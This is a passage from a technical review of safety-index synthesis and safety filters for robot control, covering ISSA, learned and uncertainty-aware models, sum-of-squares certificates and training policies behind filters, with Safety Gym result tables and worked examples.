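The robot in this example is safe as long as it stays where it is, but the filter cannot accept staying put because the predicted index would remain at zero instead of falling to −e. The grid search in ISSA's second phase would then refine its grid forever. An implementation needs a time limit and a fallback action, and the engineer must show separately that the fallback is safe.

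### A guarantee relative to a model

The theorems apply to a robot that moves exactly as f predicts. This is true by construction in the experiments, because the filter queries the same simulator that stands in for the real robot. The experiments therefore test the index and the search, but not the effect of model error. The 2023 survey by Zhao and colleagues lists "perfect simulation of the dynamics" among the assumptions behind guarantees in this field.

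On a real robot, the engineer needs a bound e on the prediction error that holds at every step, and testing alone cannot provide one. Suppose a robot runs for 10,000 steps and the error never exceeds e. If the steps are independent and conditions stay the same, this shows with 95% confidence that the error exceeds e in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 steps. At 20 steps per second, that allows a larger error about every three minutes. The proof does not rule out a collision after such an error, though one may not occur. A hard guarantee therefore also needs physical limits that keep the error below e, such as a maximum floor slope and a minimum tire grip.

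### How easy the assumptions are to meet

Other papers from the same laboratory describe such assumptions as harder to meet than the phrase "easy to meet in practice" suggests. The 2023 survey warns that some assumptions behind safety guarantees are hard to meet in real-world problems, and gives snake robots and humanoids as examples of machines too complicated for such theory. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that safe control requires strong prior knowledge of the dynamics, which is usually hard to obtain. Both statements are about safe control in general, but ISSA assumes less than most safe control methods.

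The claim is reasonable for a wheeled robot on a flat floor among stationary obstacles. An engineer can measure the limits on speed and braking, and the assumption of a single critical obstacle matters only for recovery. The claim is much weaker for a robot that works among people, because the model must predict their movements and they may approach from a direction that the robot cannot immediately back away from. The claim also covers only the formally stated assumptions, not the accuracy of the model.

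## Safety indices for learned models and other robots

ISSA needs a program that predicts the robot's next state, and its proofs cover only robots that move on a flat surface. Later methods relax both limitations. Some learn the predictive model from recorded motion, and others compute the safety index's constants automatically, so engineers do not have to write a new proof for every machine. Much of this work comes from the laboratory that developed ISSA.

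### A model that estimates its own error

Zhao and colleagues designed uncertainty-aware ISSA, published in 2023, for robots without a simulator. It learns from transitions, each of which records a state, an action and the state that followed. To these data it fits a Gaussian process, a regression method that returns two numbers for any new input z: a prediction μ and a standard deviation s, which is larger where the data say less. A function κ, the kernel, specifies how closely the outputs at two inputs are related. With data values y,

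μ(z) = κ(z)ᵀ K⁻¹ y and s²(z) = κ(z, z) − κ(z)ᵀ K⁻¹ κ(z),

where κ(z) lists the kernel values between z and each data point, and K those between the data points themselves.

Suppose a single data point has value 1, and the kernel is exp(−r²/2l²) for inputs a distance r apart. At a distance of 0.1·l from the data point, the model predicts 0.995 with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a distance of l, it predicts 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.80. The standard deviation is zero at the data point itself because the method assumes noise-free measurements.

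With probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction of the next state is off by at most β·s, where β depends on δ. The filter therefore replaces the predicted index with an upper bound,

U(x, u) = φ(μ(x, u)) + L_φ·β·s(x, u),

and accepts an action only if U(x, u) < max{φ(x) − η, 0}. The constant L_φ limits how much φ can change per unit of change in the state. Otherwise the filter searches for actions as ISSA does, evaluating U where ISSA would run the simulator.

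The bound can be very conservative. If the straight-line robot has k = 0.5 and its prediction can be off by 0.03 (the gap error in meters plus the speed error in meters per second), the error shifts φ by at most 0.03. The paper's formula gives L_φ = 2, however, so the filter adds a margin of 0.06. Full braking from top speed lowers φ by only about 0.016 in a 0.05-second step, so no action would pass the filter at φ = 0. The robot would need a larger k or a more accurate model.

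### Choosing the data and the index

To collect the data, the engineer covers the state space with a grid that has a point within distance τ of every state. At each grid point, the engineer tries actions until one raises ḋ by more than half of the gain achievable in every state, then adds the resulting transition to the data set.

A robot between grid points can then use the action stored for the nearest one. Its current safety index and next state will differ slightly from those for the grid point, and the model's predictions will be less certain. The proof therefore requires every stored action to satisfy the filter's condition by a margin large enough to cover all three effects.

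The index has n = 1 and σ = 0, and k must exceed both 1 and, at every grid point,

(η + distance lost in the step) / (gain in ḋ − allowances).

The printed formula has the wrong sign on two of the allowances, so a less accurate model would permit a smaller k. The signs are correct in the appendix's proof.

Zhao and colleagues say that the allowance for model uncertainty vanishes as the grid gets finer, but their bound on it increases with the number of data points. With four state variables, halving τ multiplies that number by 16, and the bound grows. The procedure for choosing τ, which refines the grid until a condition holds, may therefore never finish. Using only the nearest data point to bound the uncertainty would fix this, because additional noise-free data cannot make the model less certain.

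The theory assumes that in every state, some action can raise ḋ. Taken literally, this cannot hold for a robot with a top speed, because a robot already retreating at that speed cannot retreat faster. The appendix's argument covers only dangerous states in which the robot is not retreating, so a narrower assumption would be more realistic.

### What the probability covers

If φ ≤ 0 now, the theorem guarantees φ ≤ 0 at the next step with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 1% and an independent risk at every step, a robot would have only a 37% chance of keeping φ ≤ 0 for 100 steps. The error bound that Zhao and colleagues use for their robot arm is stronger because it holds for all states and actions at once with 99% probability. The 1% is therefore the risk that the model's error exceeds the bound somewhere, and it covers the whole run. This requires the kernel and the assumed limits on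 how fast the dynamics vary to be correct.

The guarantee applies to φ rather than to the distance to the obstacle. With σ = 0, the index lacks the margin included in ISSA's rule for longer time steps to prevent collisions from occurring between one sample and the next.

### Experiments with the learned model

The first test used a simulated planar arm with two joints, links of 1 m and a wall 1 m from its base. Zhao and colleagues obtained τ = 0.174, which gave 2,516 data points, and k = 2.54. They then mapped the arm's positions and sampled 100 combinations of joint speeds at each. Every sampled state had a safe action with k = 2.54, while many states had none with k = 0.1. In two simulated runs, U stayed above the true index as intended. Each run lasted two seconds (2,000 steps of 1 ms), so a joint limited to 0.1 rad/s could turn by at most 0.2 radians.

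The reported grid is too coarse for the theorem. For this arm, the constants in the paper's condition on τ are each at least 1, so even with a perfect model the condition requires τ ≤ (Δ/8)², where Δ is the gain in ḋ achievable in every state. The tip moves at no more than 0.2 m/s, so an arm at rest can gain at most 0.2 in ḋ. This limits Δ to 0.2 and τ to about 0.0006. Such a grid would have trillions of points. The result shows that the filter can work with a coarse model, but the 99% guarantee does not apply to this result.

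For the second test, in the Safety Gym environment, Zhao and colleagues switched to a deep Gaussian process, an approximation that handles far more data but has no proven error bound. They fitted it to the first million transitions from an ordinary PPO agent, about 2.5 hours of the agent's training, with no filter to keep it out of the hazards. The model predicted only readings such as acceleration and velocity, because lidar readings were too difficult.

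The table shows results for driving to goals and for pushing a box to a goal. All values are relative to plain PPO, and the cost rate covers all of training.

| Method | Goal: return | Goal: cost rate | Push: return | Push: cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.079 | 0.794 | 1.008 | 0.353 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 1.022 | 0.436 | 0.990 | 0.258 |
| PPO with a linear safety layer | 0.997 | 1.035 | 1.011 | 1.071 |
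| PPO with uncertainty-aware ISSA | 0.939 | 0.010 | 0.884 | 0.001 |

The linear safety layer also filters actions with a learned model, but it assumes that costs depend linearly on the action and ignores the model's error. It did not reduce costs. Uncertainty-aware ISSA removed about 99% of the cost in the goal task and more in the push task, and reduced the return by 6% and 12%, respectively. This is a large improvement over the soft methods, but it does not satisfy a hard constraint, which allows no violations. The comparison also leaves out the collection of the first million transitions.

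### Searching for an index on sampled states

Choosing a safety index for an arbitrary robot requires showing that infinitely many states each have a safe action. One approach is to check a finite sample and leave a margin for the states in between. *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wei and Liu, 2021) did this for robots whose dynamics are given by a neural network.

Their index has the same form as ISSA's. An evolutionary algorithm tries many settings of n, k and σ, counts the sampled states that have no safe action under each, and picks its next settings near those with the lowest counts. It only needs to check states close enough to φ = 0 to cross it in one step. Checking the whole state space also gives finite-time convergence, but may produce a more cautious index.

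If every state lies within a distance δ of a sampled one, and each sampled state has an action that beats the required decrease by

ε = k_φ·(1 + k_f·dt)·δ,

then every state has a safe action. Here k_φ and k_f limit how fast φ and the dynamics vary. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

The test system was a simulated vehicle with four state variables (two for position, plus speed and heading) and two actions. The networks had three or four layers of 50 or 100 neurons. Wei and Liu gave the vehicle 100 random collision-avoidance tasks, and counted a task as a success if the vehicle never collided and always had a safe action. An index based on distance alone failed every time. A hand-tuned index succeeded in 89 tasks, and the learned one in all 100. The learned index also succeeded in all of another 100 tasks, where the vehicle had to stay within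 a certain range of a moving target.

The search used 40,000 sampled states, equivalent to about 14 values per state variable. Speeds range from −2 to 2, so some states differ from the nearest sample by at least 0.14 in speed. With the learned k of 4.107, the margin ε would have to be at least 0.59. The reported check tested only whether each sample had a safe action, without this margin, so it is good evidence for the index but not a proof.

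Wei and Liu also report that the learned index satisfies the hand-derived planar rule. That rule assumes n ≥ 1, but the learned n is 0.172. Checking the inequality behind the rule directly shows that, with the vehicle's limits, a safe action still exists whenever the vehicle is more than about 1 cm from the obstacle's center.

The learned index is extremely cautious, however. If the vehicle must stay 0.5 m from the obstacle, then at 10 m away it may approach at no more than about 0.04 m/s, and within about 5.4 m it must retreat. Yet it needs only 0.5 m to stop from its top speed of 2 m/s. The search looked only for an index that always leaves a safe action, and the success rate didn't penalize caution either. A practical search should also reward indices that let the robot do its task.

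### Finding the action when the model is a network

ISSA treats its model as a black box, whereas Wei and Liu's filter uses the network's weights. Each neuron outputs the larger of zero and its input. The filter represents that choice with a binary variable, which turns the search for an action into a mixed-integer program that a standard solver can solve to the exact optimum. The program minimizes the distance between the next state and a desired next state instead of the distance between two actions.

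In a tracking test without obstacles, the exact method took 0.36 seconds per step on the smallest network and had an error below 10⁻⁸. Trying 100,000 random actions took 2.1 seconds and gave an average error of 0.012. The exact method is still too slow for many robots, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

*Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (Hu, Lan and Liu, 2024) replaced the 0-or-1 choices with upper and lower bounds on each neuron's output. With 100 neurons per layer, the simplest version cut the time per step from 0.338 to 0.022 seconds for a three-layer network and from 226 to 0.21 seconds for a four-layer network. A version with tighter, curved bounds predicted the next state more accurately but was slower than the exact method on some of the smaller networks.

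When the solver has only bounds on the next state instead of exact values, it may plan for a next state that the action does not produce. In a demonstration with the old kind of index, this caused a collision. Hu and colleagues therefore search for an index under which some action is safe for every next state within the bounds. With such an index, the vehicle avoided the obstacle. The search took 19.4 hours instead of 4.6, but it runs only once, before the robot starts. Their implementation estimates the worst value of φ by sampling, which weakens the guarantee.

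Both papers tested the controller on the same network it used for planning, so the results do not reflect the effect of any mismatch between the network and a real vehicle.

### Allowing for a range of models

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2022) address that difference in *Persistently Feasible Robust Safe Control by Safety Index Synthesis*. They assume control-affine dynamics ẋ = f(x) + g(x)·u, where the engineer knows only a bounded set of possible f and g for each state. Every state must have an action that satisfies φ̇ ≤ −γ(φ) under all of these models at once, where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. They again look for the constants with an evolutionary search over sampled states.

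While the robot runs, the filter must find the nearest action that satisfies one linear constraint for each possible model. This is a convex semi-infinite program, a convex problem with infinitely many constraints. The solver begins with a few constraints, finds the best action under them, looks for the model under which that action does worst, adds that model's constraint and repeats. Wei and colleagues show that this converges to the best action under all the constraints. If the possible models form an ellipsoid, the constraints reduce to a single curved constraint.

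Suppose the straight-line robot's brakes deliver between 80% and 120% of the commanded braking. At 0.9 m/s with k = 0.5 and φ = 0, the command must be at least 1.5 m/s² if the brakes are at their strongest. The solver then finds that this is too low for the weakest brakes, adds their constraint and returns 2.25 m/s². At top speed, the weakest brakes need the full command of 2.5 m/s², so 0.5 is the smallest k that works, compared with 0.4 when the braking is known exactly.

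The method also limits how large φ can get if the true dynamics fall outside the assumed set. For example, if γ(φ) = φ per second and the extra error raises φ̇ by at most 0.05 per second, then φ stays at or below 0.05. The robot remains in a slightly larger set, but the engineer must check that this set is still free of collisions.

Wei and colleagues applied the method to a planar robot and a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle. They report that their controller always had a safe action within the motor limits and was much less cautious than the alternatives. Their search suits indices with few constants and may fail to find a valid index even if one exists.

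### Proving an index with algebra

*Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2022) avoids samples. It requires that in every state with φ = 0, some action within the limits makes φ̇ negative. Earlier methods of this kind required such an action in every state, which ruled out many usable indices.

The method tries to prove that there are no counterexamples. A counterexample is a state on the boundary where even the best action gives φ̇ ≥ 0. The engineer writes this as a list of polynomial conditions, γ_i(x) ≥ 0 and ζ(x) = 0, and a solver looks for numbers p_i ≥ 0 and q such that

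P(x) = −1 − Σ p_i·γ_i(x) − q·ζ(x)

is a sum of squares of polynomials. In any counterexample, every γ_i is at least zero and ζ is zero, so P would be −1 or less. But a sum of squares is never negative, so no counterexample can exist. The solver looks for the index constants at the same time as for p_i and q.

Robot equations usually contain sines and cosines, which are not polynomials. The method replaces sin θ and cos θ with new variables a and b and adds the condition a² + b² = 1. The 2026 paper on polynomial lifting mentioned earlier also turns non-polynomial robot dynamics into polynomials to find barrier certificates.

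The paper's simplest example is an arm with one joint whose angle θ lies between 60° and 120°, with speed and acceleration limits of 1. Its index is

φ = cos θ − 0.5 − k·sin θ·θ̇,

and the wall is at θ = 60°. This case is small enough to check by hand. The hardest state is the one farthest from the wall, at 120°, because φ = 0 there only if the arm is moving quickly. A safe action exists in every boundary state if k is greater than about 1.39.

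Zhao and colleagues ran larger tests on simulated planar arms with 2 to 14 joints. Finding an index took 0.16 seconds for 2 joints and 0.42 seconds for 14. Every index the solver found passed simulations in which the arm always tried the most dangerous action. The solver found an index in 99.5% of attempts with 2 joints but in only 34.7% with 14, so an engineer may need several attempts. The arms suited the method because their joints are independent, so the problem splits into one small part per joint. In general, the number of cases can double with each additional action component, reaching 16,384 for 14.

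For a wheeled vehicle with a top speed and maximum acceleration of 1, the smallest k the solver found was 1.0001. The hand-derived rule gives 1, so in this case the automatic method can come very close to the least cautious choice. The automatic method requires the full equations of motion, and Zhao and colleagues leave black-box dynamics to future work.

### Action limits that depend on the state

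The acceleration a robot can achieve often depends on its speed. A four-legged robot can accelerate forward from a standstill but not at top speed. *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space* extends the sum-of-squares method to such limits. It also requires φ̇ < −η at every state with φ ≥ 0. The 2022 method covers only the boundary and does not ensure recovery from unsafe states. The extended method works only if the robot's equations and the formulas for its limits are known.

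In the test, a simulated wheeled robot moved at speeds between −1 and 1 m/s near one circular obstacle. In ten attempts, the solver took about 25 seconds on average and always returned a k of about 0.01. The robot reached the safe set in every run and never violated the constraint afterwards.

This k is tiny because the robot's simulated brakes are unrealistically strong. The acceleration limits let the robot reach any permitted speed within one 0.01-second time step, so at top speed it can brake at 200 m/s². The test therefore shows little about robots with ordinary brakes.

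The required condition also fails when the robot stands still at right angles to the obstacle, the same state that caused trouble for ISSA with an imperfect model. Inside the forbidden circle, this state is a counterexample for every k, so the solutions cannot be exact certificates, even though the simulations went well. A proof of recovery would have to treat this state separately.

### When the robot's dynamics change

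A safety index that is valid for an unloaded robot may not be valid when the robot carries a load. For example, if a load halves the straight-line robot's braking deceleration to 1.25 m/s², the smallest permitted k doubles to 0.8 seconds.

*Real-time Safety Index Adaptation for Parameter-varying Systems via Determinant Gradient Ascend* (2024) adjusts the safety index while the robot runs. It builds on the sum-of-squares approach, in which certain determinants must be positive for the certificate to hold, and updates the index by gradient ascent on these determinants. The method requires control-affine equations and must again keep φ̇ < −η wherever φ ≥ 0.

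A new index does not make the robot's current state safe. Suppose the straight-line robot is moving at 1 m/s with a gap of 0.4 m when its braking halves. φ was zero under the old index, but it jumps to 0.4 with k = 0.8, and the robot needs the entire 0.4 m gap to stop. To keep satisfying a hard constraint through such changes, the robot must leave extra room beforehand or change its load only when it is stationary or far from obstacles.

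### Learned certificates for black-box systems

A neural network can also serve as the safety function itself. *SABLAS* (Qin, Sun and Fan, 2022) trains a policy together with a barrier certificate, a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones and must satisfy a condition like that of a control barrier function. Training such a policy normally requires derivatives of the dynamics, which a black-box simulator does not provide. *SABLAS* changes the training objective so that the policy still receives a learning signal. In simulation, the robots stayed safe and reached their goals nearly 100% of the time, and training required far fewer samples than other black-box methods did.

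Qin and colleagues state that their certificates hold on the black-box system. But a safety rate of nearly 100% does not satisfy a hard constraint, which allows no violations.

Other researchers have trained neural barrier functions for robots with limited actions by repeatedly finding states without a safe action and retraining on them. Zhao and colleagues point out in their sum-of-squares paper that this search can get stuck and that it offers no guarantee, since failing to find such a state does not prove that none exists.

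A sum-of-squares certificate covers every state if the equations are right and the solution is exact. Sampling can also cover every state, but only with a fine enough grid and a margin to account for the states between samples. Testing a learned function on random states without such a margin gives only statistical evidence. But a robot does not visit states at random. A policy that keeps pushing towards an obstacle holds the robot near the edge of the safe set, where a missing safe action is most likely to matter.

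## Training a policy behind the filter: methods and results

ISSA can correct the actions of any policy. Zhao and colleagues tested it mainly as PPO-ISSA, in which a policy trained with PPO proposes actions and ISSA replaces the unsafe ones. The filter may reduce the reward the policy can earn, and a policy trained behind it may be dangerous without it.

### What PPO learns from

PPO (proximal policy optimization) works in rounds. In each round of these experiments, the robot takes 30,000 steps, and PPO compares the outcome of each action with what a second network predicted. It then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than predicted and lowers the probability of the others. PPO-ISSA leaves this procedure unchanged and gives PPO no information about costs.

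When the filter replaces a dangerous action with a milder one, the learner can record either the proposed action or the executed one. If PPO records the proposed action, the filter effectively becomes part of the environment. The dynamics of this combined environment stay the same throughout training, as standard convergence results require.

If PPO records the executed action, its training data includes examples of safe behavior, but its update assumes that the recorded action was sampled from the policy itself. A policy that assigns very high probability to accelerating would almost never have sampled full braking, so the update becomes unreliable.

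Zhao and colleagues do not say which action PPO records. Sun and colleagues, who use the same filter in a later method called S-3PO, record the proposed action and treat ISSA as part of the training environment.

### Why a corrected policy may not learn to be safe

Suppose the learner records proposed actions, and the straight-line robot moves at 0.9 m/s with k = 0.5, φ = 0 and steps of 0.05 seconds. The weakest braking that keeps φ from rising is about 1.71 m/s². Whether the policy proposes an acceleration of +1, 0 or −1.5 m/s², the filter executes −1.71. The next state and the reward are the same in all three cases, so they give PPO no basis for favoring −1.5 over +1.

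The policy may even learn to propose more dangerous actions. During training, PPO samples each action from a normal distribution whose mean is set by the policy. If the mean is −1.71 and the standard deviation is 0.3, half of the proposed actions brake harder than necessary. The filter lets these pass, so the robot brakes at 1.83 m/s² on average. With a mean of +1, the robot almost always brakes at exactly 1.71 m/s². If the task rewards speed, this second policy receives more reward, but without the filter it would accelerate towards the obstacle.

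When an action has two or more components, the correction depends partly on the action the policy proposed, so the policy still learns something from corrected actions. But the reward gives it no incentive to stay within the safe set without the filter.

### Whether the filter limits the reward

A policy that depends on its filter is acceptable if the filter stays on. Oh and colleagues proved that, in this case, the perfect filter described earlier need not reduce performance. It blocks only actions that would take the robot out of the maximal invariant set, which contains all states from which the robot can stay safe forever. The result holds when training starts inside this set, rewards are bounded, and the rules of the environment do not change.

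Under these assumptions, training is safe whatever actions the policy proposes. Any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges behind the filter. If the learned policy comes within ε of the best return available behind the filter, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

The last claim holds because a perfect filter never alters the actions of a safe policy, so the robot can still follow any safe policy behind it. Everything the robot does behind the filter is also safe. The best return with the filter therefore equals the best return of any safe policy without it.

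ISSA's index also excludes states from which the robot could still stop, so the same argument gives a weaker result than it does for a perfect filter. A policy trained behind ISSA can match the best policy that ISSA would never correct. The resulting loss of reward depends on the index, which is why a larger k reduced the return in the earlier experiment. The theorem also covers only the end of training, not how long learning takes.

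Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with five random seeds per method. In one task the car drove to a goal among four pillars, and in the other it circled quickly inside a square wall. A filter that simulated a fallback maneuver before approving each action allowed no violations. A second filter, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered baseline.

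In the goal task, the filtered and unfiltered versions of the same learning algorithm reached similar returns. In the circling task, the policy behind the simulating filter learned faster and ended with a higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the car from wasting experience on crashes, which are common when it circles fast near a wall. The unfiltered version's episodes also ended at the first violation, so it earned no further reward in an episode after a crash.

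### The Safety Gym experiments

Zhao and colleagues used eight task settings with the wheeled robot Point and five random seeds per method. The robot drives to a goal in the Goal task and pushes a box to a goal in the Push task. The reward at each step is the progress made, plus a bonus for reaching the goal. A new goal then appears. In Push, the robot also earns reward for getting closer to the box.

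The obstacles are either hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot can enter, or solid pillars. The cost of entering a hazard increases with how deep the robot goes, and each step in contact with a pillar has a cost of 1. There are one or four obstacles, of size 0.05 or 0.15.

The comparison includes plain PPO and the three safe-learning methods from the tests of uncertainty-aware ISSA: PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO), both with a cost limit of zero, and PPO with a linear safety layer.

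The table shows each method's return at the end of training and its cost rate, both relative to plain PPO. The cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Task, obstacles and size | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Linear safety layer | PPO-ISSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 1 hazard, 0.05 | 1.003 / 0.859 | 1.012 / 0.944 | 1.038 / 1.110 | 1.077 / 0 |
| Goal, 4 hazards, 0.05 | 0.983 / 0.797 | 1.022 / 0.676 | 1.014 / 0.963 | 0.961 / 0 |
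| Goal, 1 hazard, 0.15 | 1.086 / 0.760 | 1.011 / 0.398 | 1.018 / 1.048 | 1.008 / 0 |
| Goal, 4 hazards, 0.15 | 0.948 / 0.645 | 0.932 / 0.303 | 1.038 / 1.063 | 0.895 / 0 |
| Goal, 1 pillar, 0.15 | 0.968 / 0.239 | 0.976 / 0.494 | 1.017 / 1.063 | 1.056 / 0 |
| Goal, 4 pillars, 0.15 | 1.035 / 0.159 | 1.060 / 0.221 | 1.094 / 0.780 | 0.965 / 0 |
| Push, 1 hazard, 0.15 | 1.124 / 0.384 | 0.872 / 0.228 | 1.107 / 0.610 | 0.841 / 0 |
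| Push, 4 hazards, 0.15 | 0.720 / 0.748 | 0.758 / 0.385 | 0.914 / 1.212 | 0.727 / 0 |

PPO-ISSA had zero cost in all eight settings. None of the other methods achieved this in any setting, and the linear safety layer increased the cost rate in five of them. Zhao and colleagues attribute the layer's failure to its inaccurate linear estimate and to the cost function, which does not guarantee that at least one available action can lower the cost.

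The two soft methods did worst with a single small hazard, where their cost rates were close to plain PPO's. At the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian's cost per episode in this setting was 59% higher than plain PPO's. This is likely because the robot rarely enters such a small hazard, so these methods have little to learn from.

### What safety cost in reward

The return of PPO-ISSA ranged from 0.727 to 1.077 times that of plain PPO and averaged 0.94. The abstract's figure of 95% ± 9% instead compares PPO-ISSA with the three safe-learning methods. It matches the mean and standard deviation of 24 ratios calculated from the table, one for each method in each setting, which range from 0.75 to 1.09. The ±9% therefore describes how much the ratio varies between methods and settings, not the margin of error for the average.

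Going from one obstacle to four lowered PPO-ISSA's relative return by 0.09 to 0.12 in every pair of settings. The Push task was also harder for PPO-ISSA than the Goal task with the same hazards. To push a box, the robot has to get behind it, and a hazard may lie in the way.

The filter causes only part of this loss. Hazards are not solid, so plain PPO can drive through them without losing reward, while any safe robot has to take a detour. Even the best safe policy may therefore earn less than plain PPO. In Push with four hazards, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned about as little as PPO-ISSA, even though they still had 75% and 38% of plain PPO's cost rate. With one hazard, however, PPO-Lagrangian earned a third more than PPO-ISSA, with 38% of plain PPO's cost rate.

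In three settings, PPO-ISSA got a higher reward than plain PPO. With pillars, the filter may help by preventing collisions that slow the robot down. That would not explain the 7.7% gain with one small hazard, where there is nothing to bump into. The table reports only averages over five seeds, so differences of a few percent may be due to chance.

### Legged robots

Zhao and colleagues also tested PPO-ISSA on Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 action components. The robot had to reach goals on a floor with one hazard of size 0.15. Over five seeds, PPO-ISSA had no violations and earned the highest reward of all methods tested. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned less than plain PPO, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning to walk under a cost constraint.

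This result is encouraging because legged robots often do not meet the assumptions behind the design rule. But it comes from a single task with a single hazard, and results from the same laboratory are less favorable for other legged robots.

Sun and colleagues combined ISSA with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a predecessor of PPO. They tested it on Ant, a four-legged robot with eight action components, and Walker, a two-legged robot with ten. At the end of training, the cost per episode for Ant was 0.352 with the filter and 0.356 without it, and for Walker it was 0.206 with the filter and 0.240 without it. Over all of training, the filter roughly halved the cost rate for both robots. These reductions fall far short of a hard constraint, and a planar design rule evidently does not work for every legged robot.

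### How strong the evidence is

The zeros for Point are strong evidence that the filter works when its model is exact. The experiments are less fair as a comparison between learning methods, because ISSA can try out actions in the simulator before taking them, whereas PPO-Lagrangian and CPO must take an action to find out what it does.

The filter also uses far more simulation than the step counts show. If a search takes nine queries in each of 10 directions, as in the earlier worked example, one correction requires about 90 simulated steps. In Sun and colleagues' tests with TRPO and Point, ISSA corrected between 18% and 35% of actions at the end of training. At those rates, the filter would simulate roughly 16 to 32 steps for every step the robot takes.

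An engineer with a perfect simulator that can be reset could also train PPO-Lagrangian entirely in simulation and count violations only after moving the finished policy to the robot. The comparison would then depend on the safety of PPO-Lagrangian's final policy instead of its safety during training. Uncertainty-aware ISSA had to learn its model and did not quite reach zero cost, which gives some idea of how much the perfect model contributes.

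The settings for the soft methods may also put them at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues used the benchmark's hand-tuned defaults but changed the cost limit to zero, and defaults tuned for one limit may not suit another.

The experiments depart from the discrete-time theorem by setting η = 0, but this matters only for recovery from unsafe states. A robot that starts in the invariant safe set can stay there with η = 0, provided that a safe action always exists.

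Settings with four hazards may violate the assumption of a single critical obstacle, but a robot can stay safe without that assumption when the obstacles are stationary and n = 1. The zero safety violations in these settings are therefore less surprising than they seem, and they provide no evidence about crowds of moving obstacles.

The choice of k is harder to reconcile with the theory. The smaller value, k = 0.375, satisfies the continuous-time rule only at speeds up to about 0.94 m/s, and the paper does not state Point's top speed. If Point can go faster, some states have no safe action under the filter's definition.

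As in the earlier example with k = 0.3, a robot in such a state would not necessarily crash. With a very small σ, full braking when φ reaches zero still prevents a violation if v is at most 5k, or about 1.9 m/s. The experiments could have zero cost even if k was too small for the proof, so the result does not confirm that the theorem's conditions were met.

### Making the policy aware of its corrections

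If nothing in the reward discourages unsafe proposals, the simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty whenever the filter intervenes. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2025) analyzes this and other ways of adapting training to a filter. Bejarano and colleagues use a model predictive safety filter, which needs no explicit description of the safe set, but they note that the training changes also suit other filters. Zhao and colleagues point out that this approach, unlike ISSA, relies on an analytical model of the robot.

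Earlier methods used three kinds of penalty: a fixed amount, an amount proportional to the size of the correction, and one designed for a particular filter. In the braking example, a fixed penalty is the same for proposals of +1 and −1.5 m/s². A proportional penalty is about 13 times as large for +1, because the filter corrects that proposal by 2.71 m/s² and the other by 0.21 m/s². This gives the policy an incentive to move its proposals towards the safe range even when they don't yet reach it.

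Bejarano and colleagues aim for the best combined performance of policy and filter, and do not try to phase the filter out. According to their summary of earlier work, training behind a filter makes learning more efficient because the robot explores only safe states, and it occasionally improves final performance.

Adapting the policy to the filter can also prevent chattering, in which the filter repeatedly corrects a policy that keeps steering towards an unsafe action. Oh and colleagues attribute reports of chattering to policies that don't account for their filter. They prove that a policy trained behind a perfect filter can reach the best return without a penalty, because its training includes the effects of every correction. A penalty changes the objective, and a large one may make the policy keep further from obstacles than the task requires.

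### S-3PO: an imagined cost

Sun and colleagues wanted a policy that stays safe without its filter, so that the robot needs no simulator after training. Their method, Safe Set Guided State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (S-3PO), keeps ISSA on during training and charges the policy for what would have happened without it. For a proposed action u and a corrected action u*, the "imaginary cost" is

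Δφ = φ(f(x, u)) − φ(f(x, u*)).

In the braking example, the corrected action leaves φ at zero. Accelerating at +1 m/s² would have raised φ to about 0.071, and braking at only 1.5 m/s² would have raised it to about 0.006. These values are the imagined costs of the two proposals. A safe proposal has an imagined cost of zero because the filter leaves it unchanged.

This cost is proportional to the size of the correction for the straight-line robot, but not necessarily for a robot that also turns, because equally large changes in steering and braking may affect φ very differently. Sun and colleagues compared both costs for Point with four hazards, and the policy trained on the imagined cost had the lower cost rate.

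S-3PO limits the largest imagined cost in an episode instead of the total. It tracks the highest cost so far and adds only the amount by which each new cost exceeds it. Imagined costs of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02 therefore add 0.01, 0.02 and 0, which sum to the maximum, 0.03. The policy update optimizes for reward under the constraint that the expected maximum is at most zero.

If a policy never triggers the filter, the robot follows the same path with or without it. In a deterministic environment, a policy with zero imagined cost from a given safe starting state is therefore also safe from that state without the filter.

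The theorem about S-3PO concerns expected cost, and Sun and colleagues leave the formal link between it and actual safety for future work. In principle the gap is small, because the imagined cost is never negative, so an expected cost of exactly zero means that the filter intervenes with probability zero.

Reaching exactly zero is harder because the update uses an upper bound on the expected maximum, and this bound can be zero only if the new policy never triggers the filter. When S-3PO cannot satisfy its constraint, it makes a recovery update that lowers the imagined cost. Early in training, these updates ignore reward, but later they also require that the reward not fall.

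### What S-3PO achieved

Sun and colleagues trained most policies for 6 million steps, in 200 rounds of 30,000. Besides Point, Ant and Walker, they used Swimmer, a robot with three links and two action components. The table shows the cost per episode at the end of training, averaged over two random seeds. TRPO-ISSA uses the same filter as S-3PO but no imagined cost.

| Robot and obstacles | Filter on: TRPO-ISSA | Filter on: S-3PO | No filter: TRPO | Filter removed: TRPO-ISSA | Filter removed: S-3PO |
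|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1 hazard | 0 | 0 | 0.508 | 0 | 0 |
| Point, 4 hazards | 0.014 | 0 | 0.262 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.015 | 0 | 0.521 | 0.087 | 0.171 |
| Point, 1 pillar | 0.002 | 0 | 0.241 | 0 | 0 |
| Point, 4 pillars | 0.043 | 0 | 0.411 | 0.120 | 0.011 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 0.071 | 0 | 3.155 | 0.691 | 0.015 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.384 | 0.260 | 0.031 |
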